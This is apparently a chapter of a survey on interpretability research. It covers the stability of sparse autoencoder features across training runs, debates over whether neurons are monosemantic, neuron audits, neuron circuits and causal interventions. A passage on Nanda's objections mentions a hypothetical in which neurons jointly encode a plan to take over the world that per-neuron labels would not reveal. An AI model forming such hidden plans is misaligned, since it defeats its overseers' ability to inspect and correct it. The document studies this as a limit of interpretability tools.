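*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares pairs of autoencoders trained on the same data in the same order, differing only in their starting weights. Paulo and Belrose matched the latents of each pair one-to-one, once by encoder weights and once by decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

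Two directions can be up to about 46 degrees apart and still meet this threshold. Few random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions would be that close, but the colour axis and the *u* axis are only 45 degrees apart, so the threshold would not distinguish between the two descriptions of the four objects.

Even so, two dictionaries of about 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B, an open language model, shared only 30 per cent of their latents. Two dictionaries of about 33,000 latents for Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, shared 42 per cent. Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more autoencoders on Pythia-160M. About 35 per cent of the latents in a typical dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

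Many of these latents still seemed meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description accurately predicted when it would activate. A single run therefore misses some units that researchers would find informative. Overlap between runs rose with longer training but fell as dictionaries grew, so larger dictionaries don't seem to solve the problem.

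In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2 and estimated how often each latent reappeared in other runs. The average was about 75 per cent. This is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, but the two studies used different models and dictionaries, and a match here required only similar decoder directions. About half the latents were "stable", reappearing in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and another 10 per cent were "unstable", reappearing in at most 5 per cent.

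The unstable latents were less important individually. Removing them harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions less than removing a quarter as many stable ones did. The unstable latents also responded more often to superficial patterns such as word fragments.

However, the unstable latents from different runs lay in much the same lower-dimensional part of activation space. Two runs can recover the same plane but with different axes. To test this explanation, Gerasimov and colleagues created artificial data with 100 features in 32 dimensions and placed 20 of the features in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 in nearly every run, but latents for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The simulation shows that latents can be unstable when their features share a few dimensions, but not that this explains every unstable latent in a language model.

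In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) found that latents with close neighbours were more likely to recur across runs in autoencoders for Pythia-70M. If we picked one stable and one unstable latent at random, the stable one would be in the more crowded region about 82 per cent of the time. They had expected latents in crowded regions to be less stable, because each run could learn different directions there.

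The latents that recur in crowded regions seem to be the same units, rather than different ones that match only because their directions are close. Matched latents also activated on the same tokens, with a typical correlation of 0.90, while the correlation with the second-best match was at most 0.03. Shared dimensions may still explain why other latents are unstable, but crowding alone does not make a latent unstable.

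### Sparsity and the type of autoencoder

Gerasimov and colleagues also compared several types of autoencoder on the same layer, each with 16,384 latents. Explained variance is the share of the variation in activations that an autoencoder's reconstruction captures.

| Type | Active latents | Explained variance | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
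| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

The most stable dictionary reconstructs the activations least accurately, so a researcher who values stability would choose a different dictionary from one who values accuracy. But greater stability does not always mean lower accuracy, since the second JumpReLU autoencoder is as accurate as the last TopK one and has a third as many unstable latents.

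Allowing more active latents makes TopK dictionaries less stable. In Lim and colleagues' experiments, 64 per cent of latents were stable with 64 active at a time, 56 per cent with 128 and 3 per cent with 256. With 256 active, most latents never activated, but even among the rest only about 16 per cent were stable.

### Changing the data

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on small samples with a reference trained on activations from 500 million tokens. A BatchTopK autoencoder for Gemma 2 trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed activations nearly as well as the reference, but only 2 per cent of its latents matched the reference's by Paulo and Belrose's criterion. That share rose to 17 per cent with 25 million tokens and 29 per cent with 50 million. Two autoencoders can therefore reconstruct the same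 activations about equally well using mostly different latents.

Training on much more data reduces the differences between seeds but does not remove them. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main set-up, the share of unstable latents fell early in training and levelled off at about 8 per cent, even with 10 billion tokens. Ghosh and colleagues proved that smaller and larger samples eventually lead to the same units if, among other conditions, all the best dictionaries contain the same units and training finds one of them. More data can't replace the first condition, which is the uniqueness that the mathematical proofs try to establish.

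The choice of data matters as well as the amount. Ghosh and colleagues chose activations that were as far apart as possible instead of sampling at random. In 79 per cent of comparisons, this produced latents whose descriptions predicted their activations better, but the reconstructions were generally worse. Dorrell found that real dictionaries met his conditions for an optimal dictionary on the data used to train them, but increasingly failed to meet them on less similar data. A dictionary therefore describes how a network processes a particular body of text.

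### Networks with random weights

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares sparse autoencoders trained on Pythia models, with up to 6.9 billion parameters, to ones trained on copies with random weights, which had learned nothing. A language model described what activated each latent, then used the description to judge whether the tokens marked in a text were ones that activated it.

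In many settings, latents from random networks scored about as well as latents from trained ones. The scores fell to nearly chance only when Heap and colleagues replaced each token's input with fresh random noise, so that a repeated word had a different input each time. Text itself contains sparse patterns, such as recurring words, and a random network may preserve or amplify them. An autoencoder can then find latents that are easy to describe but aren't evidence of what the network has learned.

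In trained networks, however, latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, which suggests more abstract features. In random networks, they mostly continued to respond to one or a few tokens. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable latents disappeared, although many descriptions still scored well. Recurrence across seeds is therefore stronger evidence for a unit than a plausible description is.

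### The objection to a complete catalogue

Some researchers hoped that a large enough dictionary would list everything a network represents, so that they could check each item for signs of danger. This plan relies on what critics call the strong feature hypothesis, which holds that a network's computation consists entirely of operations on features, each with its own direction and a meaning people can understand in isolation. The weaker claim that networks represent some properties as directions has much better support.

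A larger dictionary does not always contain more knowledge. In an example from Leask and colleagues, a dictionary for three colours and three shapes grows from six latents, one for each colour and each shape, to nine, one for each combination. The larger dictionary no longer has a latent for blue.

Some units may also have no meaning on their own. A computer program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, and a network could have something similar. The counter would be essential to the computation but wouldn't correspond to anything in the input or output, so a list of the texts that activate it might look random.

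The most basic objection is that a network may have knowledge that no unit represents. The philosopher Daniel Dennett described a chess program's designer who complained that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". One could predict the rival program's moves from this description, but no part of the program contained that rule. The preference resulted from many other processes working together. A complete catalogue of such a program's explicit representations could still leave out this preference.

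The experiments on larger dictionaries support the first objection. The other two are harder to test, because failing to find a unit doesn't prove that none exists. None of the objections shows that dictionaries are useless. Paulo and Belrose regard a dictionary as one practical way of dividing up activation space, and Leask and colleagues recommend choosing its size to suit the task.

### Nested dictionaries

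Matryoshka autoencoders are designed to keep general latents as the dictionary grows. In the 16,384-latent version that Ghosh and colleagues tested, the first 512 latents have to reconstruct the activations by themselves, as do the first 1,536, the first 3,584, the first 7,680 and the whole dictionary. A small group has too few latents to represent commas and question marks separately, so training favors a general "punctuation" latent, and later groups can add the details.

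This helps with absorption but can cause another distortion. In the example with A and B, suppose the first group contains a single latent. If we ignore the sparsity penalty and the constant terms, the best latent activates whenever A does, even when B is also active, so the gap is gone. But its direction is tilted 22.5 degrees from A towards B, because a third of the inputs with A also contain B. Researchers call this mixing "hedging".

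Gerasimov and colleagues tested a related design that nests the number of active latents instead of the groups in the dictionary. With 64 active latents, only 2.8 per cent of the dictionary was unstable, compared with 9.8 per cent for an ordinary TopK autoencoder, but explained variance fell from 89.2 to 87.6 per cent. Nesting can make latents more reproducible, though researchers still have to choose the nesting levels.

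### Consistency as a standard

Other researchers want to judge dictionaries by whether their units recur. *Position*, the 2025 paper that called for more consistent features, takes this approach. Ghosh and colleagues recommend an explicit reproducibility check for any claim about individual latents.

Gerasimov and colleagues showed that researchers can also build a dictionary this way. They pooled latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates and used the ones that recurred most often to initialize a new autoencoder. After brief further training, the new autoencoder had few unstable latents and reconstructed the activations almost as well as an ordinary one. This method removes much of the influence of the seed, but it requires training several autoencoders first.

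There is reason to reject a unit that appears in only one run, but consistency across runs is not enough to show that a unit is a feature. Principal component analysis finds the same axes every time on the same data if the variances along them differ, yet few researchers would conclude from this alone that those axes are the network's features.

### A statistical test for "real" features

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, points out that comparing thousands of latents with a label will produce many correlations by chance. To control for this, Enkhbayar uses knockoffs, synthetic copies of the latents that have the same correlations with one another as the originals but add no information about the label. A classifier receives both sets, and a latent passes only if it is sufficiently more important to the classifier than its copy.

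Enkhbayar applied the test to the 512 most active of 32,768 latents for one layer of Pythia-70M, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews, labelled positive or negative. The test selected 129 latents, with a threshold meant to keep the expected share of false discoveries to 10 per cent. This guarantee relies on modelling the latents' strengths as Gaussian, which fits poorly because they are never negative and often zero.

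The word "real" also overstates what the test can show. Enkhbayar describes the other 75 per cent as noise or spurious correlations, but they only failed to show a clear enough connection with sentiment. A latent for legal citations would fail this test however well it described the network. The test is useful for deciding which latents are related to a given label, but somebody has to supply the label.

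### Representational atoms

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, propose a definition that applies to any candidate units, whether neurons or latents. A set of directions qualifies as atoms if it reconstructs each state from at most *K* of them and

μ < 1/(2*K* − 1),

where μ is the largest overlap between any two directions, measured with an inner product derived from the activations. The condition ensures that no state has two different descriptions that each use at most *K* atoms.

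If 50 atoms can be active at once, this condition requires every overlap to be below about 0.01. But any set of 16,384 unit vectors in 2,304 dimensions must include a pair with an overlap of at least 0.019, whichever inner product is used. The condition can therefore hold for every pair only if *K* is 26 or less.

Hu and colleagues therefore use scores that allow for partial success. Fidelity is the share of variance that the units reconstruct. Stability measures how close the units come to satisfying the condition. A stability score of 98 means roughly that the condition holds if we exclude the most extreme 2 per cent of overlaps and activation counts. This kind of stability is a property of a single dictionary, unlike stability across seeds. The scores below are averages over six layers of the smaller Gemma 2 model, using text from Wikipedia.

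| Autoencoder | Fidelity | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope, larger dictionary | 75.5 | 67.4 |
| ReLU | 75.5 | 85.6 |
| TopK | 88.7 | 39.3 |
| JumpReLU | 94.9 | 98.4 |
| BiJumpReLU | 97.3 | 99.8 |

Neurons had high fidelity but low stability. BiJumpReLU, which lets latents have negative as well as positive strengths, had the best average on both measures in all eight combinations of model and dataset, including two image generators. Hu and colleagues also found that more stable atoms tended to have clearer meanings.

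They then compared the atoms with HowNet, a database in which experts divide word meanings into small components called sememes. A few atoms matched a whole sememe, but most sememes corresponded to combinations of atoms from different layers. Some combinations also included words that fitted a sememe but lacked that label in HowNet.

The definition is more explicit than most accounts of a feature, and researchers can apply it without human labels. But it assumes that the right units are sparse and easy to tell apart, and more than one dictionary can satisfy it. In the absorption example, separate directions for A and B have no overlap and *K* is 2, so the limit is one third. Directions for "A without B" and "A with B" overlap by 0.71, but only one is active at a time, so *K* is 1 and the limit is 1. Both dictionaries reconstruct the data perfectly, and with ordinary angles the directions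 in both qualify as atoms.

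## Audits and human ratings of single neurons

Neurons are part of the network, so everyone who studies the same model starts with the same ones, whereas a sparse autoencoder's units depend on its seed, size and sparsity level. But someone still has to judge whether the inputs that activate a neuron belong together. Researchers began arguing about that judgement again in 2026, when one of them proposed a new explanation for the field's most famous example.

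### The cat and car neuron

Olah and colleagues reported in *Zoom In* that neuron 4e:55 of InceptionV1, a 2014 image-recognition network from Google, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. When they generated images that activated it as strongly as possible, they saw eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. They concluded that the neuron was not detecting something that cats and cars have in common.

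Nick Cammarata, a co-author who now works at the AI company Goodfire, has since changed his mind. His October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that researchers misread the classic examples of polysemanticity. In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger thezvi quotes the passage in which Cammarata looks again at images he had seen hundreds of times, asks what single thing the neuron might detect, and answers that it might be a V shape.

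One neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars seen at an angle, which are all pointed. A pool table's corner and the front of a bullet train also activate it, according to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* adds fox faces and V-shaped flames, and reports that rounded shapes inhibit the neuron. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron does not fire for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

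The two readings make different predictions about some images.

| Image | If the neuron mixes cats and cars | If the neuron detects V shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Cat's face with a pointed outline | fires | fires |
| Cat's face with a rounded outline | fires | silent |
| Corner of a pool table | silent | fires |
| Snail's shell | silent | silent |

Only the two middle rows can distinguish between the readings. The pool table, the bullet train and the flames belong in the third row and are evidence against a simple mixture. Pictures of cats and cars with the V shape edited out would test the second row.

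How strongly the neuron responds also matters. If a flame activates it a tenth as strongly as a cat does, the V shape is only part of what the neuron detects. The neuron might add up several kinds of evidence, such as a V shape, whiskers and shiny metal, and respond most when they occur together. HeadTopics reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature. That description fits a neuron that adds up evidence at least as well as it fits a pure V detector.

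Researchers would also have to define "V shape" before looking at the results. A dobermann's muzzle is fairly pointed, but someone who already knew that the neuron ignored dobermanns might say the muzzle isn't really a V. Cat legs, the third item in the 2020 description, are not obviously V-shaped.

Even if researchers had done all these tests and knew how strongly the neuron responds to every possible image, one of them could call it a V detector and another a detector of cats, cars, foxes, flames and pool tables. If both descriptions were accurate, they would predict the same activations. Whether the neuron detects one thing or five would then depend on which predicates are basic, as it did for "circle" and "matched". Cammarata uses this freedom when he is stuck, by asking how he would describe a neuron to someone without using groups of nouns. He also writes that polysemanticity is often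 "more a claim about the observer than the neuron".

The two accounts also make different predictions. On the superposition account, the network puts cats and cars together because they rarely appear together, and many other pairs would have worked almost as well. A network trained from different starting weights should then often pair cats with something else. If the V shape is the reason, neurons that group cats with cars should keep appearing in these retrained networks. Cammarata reports that InceptionV1 itself has more than a hundred neurons that each detect a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects. That many would be surprising if the groupings were coincidences, although he found these neurons after he had started looking for shared poses.

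### Retraining InceptionV1

Cammarata accepts that the last layer of InceptionV1 is hard to interpret. Almost none of its neurons were easy to understand when researchers first studied it. He attributes this to flaws in the network's design that kept its deep layers from learning well, and to weak tools that made those layers seem even harder to interpret.

To test this, he trained versions with newer design features, keeping the size and training data the same. In these versions, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. He also varied the size of the network by a factor of 300. Smaller networks had neurons for broader categories, such as one for many kinds of car, while larger networks had separate neurons for different kinds.

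This is better evidence than the new reading of 4e:55, because superposition predicts that a network with too few neurons will combine unrelated things, and Cammarata found that it combined similar things instead. The result still relies on his judgement of what is easy to interpret. It also concerns image networks, which may have less to represent than language models.

Cammarata also reinterprets the circuit for which he and Olah introduced the word "superposition", in which a car detector seemed to spread across neurons for dogs. They had assumed that later neurons recovered the car from that combination. He now writes that no later neuron does, and that he knows of no second published circuit of this kind. Other researchers can check the first claim, because the network's weights are public. Neither claim affects Elhage and colleagues' demonstration of superposition in toy models, which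 did store five features in two dimensions. How often large networks do the same remains an open question.

### The 90 per cent estimate

The figure that attracted the most attention is for Qwen3-32B, an open language model. Each of its neurons computes two weighted sums, passes one through a smooth function similar to the ReLU, and multiplies the result by the other sum, so its activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative. Cammarata counts the two signs separately and calls them poles.

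He estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 per cent. He calls the audit preliminary and says that the numbers depend on several choices:

- **Weak activations.** One neuron responds strongly to Donald Trump and weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with him. Another responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Including weaker activations gives a neuron more jobs.
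- **The scale for "strong".** An auditor can take a fixed percentage of a neuron's activations or everything above some fraction of its maximum. These rules select different texts.
- **What counts as one thing.** An idiom and its equivalent in another language could be one job or two.
- **The tool.** Some of the Titanic neuron's activations seemed unrelated to ships until Cammarata noticed that the next word was "boat". The tool had looked only at the preceding text.

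In the small sets of neurons that Cammarata has examined more closely, about 97 per cent were not arbitrary mixtures when he considered only strong activations.

Counting poles makes the figure higher than it would be for whole neurons. Suppose that each pole has a 90 per cent chance of having one main job, and that the two poles of a neuron are independent. Then only 81 per cent of neurons would have one main job at each pole, and even those neurons would not necessarily have one meaning, because the two jobs could be unrelated. There are still good reasons to separate the poles, since the network can use positive and negative activations differently.

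The categories also have no obvious place for a pole with two unrelated functions. Such a pole would presumably be classed as not yet understood, where it would look the same as a pole whose common theme nobody has found. So although an audit of this kind can show that few neurons are hard to explain, it cannot easily show that a neuron is an arbitrary mixture.

Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata has used modern AI tools to re-examine GPT-2 XL, a model with 307,200 neurons that a project he started at OpenAI had already studied. He thinks about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. Earlier audits produced much lower numbers. The OpenAI project found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure, and in "Towards Monosemanticity" the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 on a scale of interpretability.

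A random sample of that size has a margin of error of only about 4 percentage points. The model has not changed, so nearly all of the increase must come from better tools or a different standard. It is hard to tell how much comes from each, and thezvi warns against treating the rise from 1.7 to 90 per cent as a like-for-like comparison.

### Is the standard too loose?

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata's definition of a neuron with one meaning is too loose. According to IBTimes UK, several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him.

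The objection is strongest against what Cammarata calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts with one job and adds related ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself". Each step makes sense, but "do it yourself" does not contain "iy", so the first and last items have nothing in common. Goodman's three discs had the same structure, since each pair shared a colour but no colour was common to all three. If a chain of reasonable steps is enough to make several jobs count as one, a long enough chain could connect almost anything.

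A more convincing example is a neuron that Cammarata found in a frontier language model. It responded mostly to "pr" but also to some web addresses in Base64 and to some Bengali text. The mixture looked arbitrary until he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, and found "pr" there too. Anyone can repeat the decoding, and the result doesn't depend on what they hoped to find. The V shape is somewhere between these two cases, because people can check it on new images but have to agree on what counts as a V.

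Murphy and Medin's point about plums and lawnmowers explains why the difference matters. A person determined to find a common property will find one, so a plausible description is weak evidence by itself. A control would be to mix the top examples of two neurons at random and ask the same auditors to describe the result. If they often found one main job for these mixtures too, the 90 per cent figure would mean very little. Bolukbasi and colleagues found something similar in BERT, where random directions seemed as meaningful as neurons.

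Nanda also thinks it will be hard to guarantee a complete picture of what a neuron does. *Hindustan Times* gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that becomes part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Labelling each neuron correctly would not reveal the plan. According to a summary of an MIT Technology Review article in *Media Monitor* (2026), Cammarata accepts that it is an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

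The same article quotes two other sceptics. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center writes that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models. Hilton's figure is compatible with Cammarata's because they measure different things, just as a person could know 90 per cent of the words in a foreign book and still not follow the argument.

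### Asking people to predict instead of describe

One way to avoid arguments about descriptions is to ask people to predict what a unit will do. Julien Colin and colleagues did this in *Local vs Distributed Representations* (2024), which compares neurons in an image network with directions that a sparse method extracted from whole layers. In three experiments with a total of 560 participants, people looked at images that strongly activated a unit and then judged which new image went with them, without having to name the unit.

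People found the extracted directions easier to interpret than the neurons, especially in the deepest layers. The directions also contributed more to the network's decisions.

The larger gap in deep layers fits superposition, but it also fits Cammarata's view that deep layers in some networks learn badly. The task measures whether people can recognise what a unit responds to, which is not quite the same as whether it responds to one thing. Someone who sees cats and cars among the examples could correctly choose another cat without noticing a V shape. People could also miss the one property that a neuron consistently detects, perhaps because they look for objects before shapes. Cammarata had studied InceptionV1 for thousands of hours before he saw the V.

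### Grouping activations by what they do

A month after Cammarata's essay, his colleagues at Goodfire published a technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They accept that calling a neuron monosemantic or polysemantic can depend on what someone counts as a single concept, so they judge neurons mainly by their function and secondarily by the similarity of the texts that activate them.

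For each neuron, they traced which earlier neurons drive its activation and which later neurons use its output. They then grouped its activations into modes by the role the neuron plays in each. Two texts that look unrelated can belong to the same mode if the neuron plays the same role in both.

To apply this criterion to 4e:55, a researcher would check whether the same earlier neurons activate it for cats and for cars. If detectors of slanted edges activate it in both cases, and later neurons use the result in the same way, the neuron has one mode. It has two if whisker detectors activate it for cats and headlight detectors activate it for cars. The result doesn't depend on whether the person running the test has a word for "V".

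To apply the criterion, researchers have to decide how similar two circuits must be to count as one mode, because no two texts activate exactly the same neurons to exactly the same degree. A strict rule would give each text its own mode, and a lenient one would give every neuron a single mode. But researchers can choose how finely to divide the network's computation without deciding whether cats resemble cars.

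Tigges and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks called experts. Most neurons had a single mode, or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their effect on the output. Others had a few modes. One neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues state that some neurons are polysemantic.

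Counting a neuron as simple because one mode dominates makes sense for explaining the model's usual behaviour but is riskier for safety work, where the rare mode might be the one that matters.

They also tested written descriptions of neurons, which AI agents produced by running experiments. A second model received only the description and had to predict the neuron's behaviour.

| Test | Result |
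|---|---|
| Tell a passage that activates the neuron from random text | 95 per cent correct |
| Replace the neuron's strong activations with predicted ones | recovers 73 per cent of the damage that could be repaired |
| Write text that activates the neuron | stronger activation than anywhere in 10 billion tokens |

These tests address part of Nanda's objection, because a description that is too loose should make poor predictions. The first test is fairly easy, since random text usually has nothing to do with the neuron's topic. The second is harder, because the description has to predict the activation at each token. The third shows that the description captures what activates the neuron well enough to generalize beyond the examples, though other things may also activate it.

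Most of this evidence concerns strong activations. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when their activation is above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. The model depended more on stronger activations, and the description also worked better for them.

### How many neurons does a model need at once?

To show that weak activations matter little, Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 most strongly activated of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's router-selected experts. Removing the other 92.2 per cent on each pass through the model raised the loss by only 2.9 per cent.

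inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the test on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. The study fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9 per cent and measured how many neurons each model had to keep. In all four families of dense models, which do not use experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, for example, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent. But the number of neurons rose, because the models themselves grew much faster than the share fell.

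| Family | Range of sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Which of the two trends seems more important depends on the purpose. The small share suggests that each neuron is specialised, but the large number means that a full account of a single token in the largest Gemma 3 model would have to cover 286,000 neurons, even if each had a perfect label.

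The study also found that Goodfire's 92.2 per cent excludes the model's shared expert, which processes every token and which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. If we count its neurons too, their rule keeps about 18 per cent of the model's active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together reduces this to 12 per cent for the same rise in loss.

In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which sends only certain tokens to each expert. When inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, the neurons looked almost as selective. This may not hold for the model that Goodfire studied, whose router depends much less on which token it receives.

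None of this tests whether each neuron has one main job. A model could use many neurons at once, each with a clear role, or only a few, each doing several unrelated things. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) also points out that outsiders cannot know whether Goodfire's methods would work on models whose designs companies keep secret.

### One concept per neuron and one concept at a time

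Most audits examine what activates a neuron, but Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what a neuron contributes to the output. When a neuron in a language model's MLP layer is active, it adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream, so only the vector's strength and sign vary between inputs.

Their main example is a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It helps the model produce "John" both when the text is about a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and when it asks who wrote the fourth Gospel. Someone who looked only at the inputs would see computer security and the Bible and call the neuron polysemantic, even though the output is the same name in both cases. An automated description of what activates the neuron did not mention "John".

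Shone and Dunlap report that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. This figure counts individual cases, so it does not mean that 99 per cent of neurons have one meaning. Three invented neurons show why.

| What the neuron adds | One concept per neuron? | One concept at a time? |
|---|---|---|
| "John" whenever it is active | yes | yes |
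| "John" when its activation is negative, "river" when it is positive | no | yes |
| "John" and "river" together whenever it is active | no | no |

The second neuron never adds two concepts at once, so it would contribute nothing to the 1 per cent. Yet labelling it would take two labels and a rule for when each applies. "One concept at a time" is therefore the weaker claim. It is enough for explaining a particular output, because the neuron's contribution to that output has a clear meaning, but not for building a catalogue with a single entry for each neuron.

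The result is still evidence against superposition in neurons because a neuron's output vector is fixed. If a neuron helped to represent both cats and cars in superposition, it would add a little of both each time it fired, and other neurons would have to cancel the part that didn't belong. Shone and Dunlap rarely saw such double contributions. If they had only counted how often two unrelated concepts appeared in the same input, we would have expected a low number under superposition too, because it works best for concepts that rarely occur together.

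The figure depends on how they read the vectors, using a tool called the J-lens, and on which concepts count as unrelated. For example, "John" could be one concept or two, since the apostle and the password cracker share only a name.

They also looked at facts, which seem to be spread over many neurons. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact. So a fact can have no neuron of its own and still be readable from several neurons together.

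In a companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) test whether neurons are useful in practice. Without training anything, they chose neurons by the texts that activate each one and by what it adds to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. In AxBench, sparse autoencoder latents similarly did worse than labelled directions. In Shone and Dunlap's steering tests, the neurons' output vectors worked about as well as trained methods.

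### Circuits made of neurons

If neurons are reasonable units, a small number of them should be able to account for a particular behaviour. Researchers replaced neurons with sparse autoencoder features partly because a behaviour might be spread thinly over thousands of neurons. Arora and colleagues compared neurons with these features by looking for circuits, small sets of units that together produce a behaviour.

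Arora and colleagues studied subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is". Some sentences were harder, such as those beginning "The secretaries near the cars", where another noun separates the subject from the verb. For each type of sentence, they used 300 example pairs to rank the units by importance and tested the highest-ranked ones on 40 other pairs.

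To test a circuit, they replaced the activation of every unit outside it with that unit's average. They then measured how strongly the model still preferred the right verb, using the difference between the scores it gives to the two forms. If *m* is that difference, the circuit's faithfulness is

(*m*(circuit) − *m*(nothing)) / (*m*(whole model) − *m*(nothing)),

where "nothing" means that every unit has its average activation. Suppose that the whole model prefers "are" by 4 points, the circuit alone by 3.6, and the model with everything averaged by 0. The circuit's faithfulness is then 0.9. They also averaged the circuit's own units and left the rest alone. If this reduces the preference to 0.2, the same formula gives 0.05, which they call the circuit's completeness. A perfect circuit scores 1 on the first measure and 0 on the second.

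Earlier comparisons made neurons look bad partly because many used the output of an MLP layer, after the last set of weights has mixed the neurons together. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations before this mixing, where the neurons form a privileged basis, and the circuits became about 100 times smaller.

Sparse autoencoders still had a small advantage, which disappeared when Arora and colleagues changed the method for ranking units. The old method estimates a unit's importance by gradually changing its activation from its value on one example to its value on the other, and the estimates are noisy in deep networks. The new method, RelP, replaces the model's nonlinear steps with linear approximations for each input and needs only one backward pass. With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both measures. The final tests used the original model, so the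 approximation affected only the choice of neurons.

Neurons also have the practical advantage of leaving no reconstruction error. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs activations imperfectly, so a circuit made of its latents either leaves something out or includes an error term that nobody can interpret.

A few neurons can be enough to explain one grammatical choice even if the model uses a great many to write the sentence, so a circuit of 200 neurons is compatible with inneratom-ai's finding that a model needs many thousands for each token. Arora and colleagues needed only to preserve the choice between two forms of one verb, and they set the other neurons to their averages. The inneratom-ai test required preserving the model's predictions for ordinary text with the other neurons set to zero.

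## Experiments that intervene on what the network computes

Arora and colleagues tested their circuits by changing activations inside the network and measuring the effect on its output. Researchers call such a change an intervention, and some propose using interventions to choose the units as well. On this view, the right units are the quantities the network uses to solve a task, which researchers can recognise because changing one has a predictable effect on the answer. Tigges and colleagues applied a similar idea when they grouped each neuron's activations by role, but interventions can also test quantities that involve many neurons.

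The proposal is attractive because the effect of a change doesn't depend on anyone's vocabulary. But someone still has to decide what to change.

### Swapping part of one computation into another

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) discusses a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The participant sees two pairs of objects and judges whether both pairs show the same relation. For example, two diamonds show the same relation as two identical smiling faces, because the objects match within each pair, but not the same relation as two different faces. An obvious algorithm checks separately whether the objects in each pair match, then compares the two results.

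Geiger and colleagues describe a small network for this task. It receives four numbers, each 0 or 1, that stand for the objects. Its first layer has two neurons for the first pair, ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) and ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁), and two similar neurons for the second pair. Let *a* be the sum of the first two activations and *b* the sum of the other two. Each sum is 0 if the pair matches and 1 if it doesn't. The later layers compute

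*y* = ReLU(|*a* − *b*| − 0.99(*a* + *b*)),

and the answer is "yes" if *y* is 0 and "no" if it is positive.

In an interchange intervention, an experimenter runs the network on two inputs, copies part of the internal state from one run into the other, and lets the network finish the computation.

| Run | Inputs | First-pair neurons | Second-pair neurons | *y* | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input A | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | yes |
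| Input B | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 | yes |
| Input A, with the second-pair neurons copied from B | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0.01 | no |

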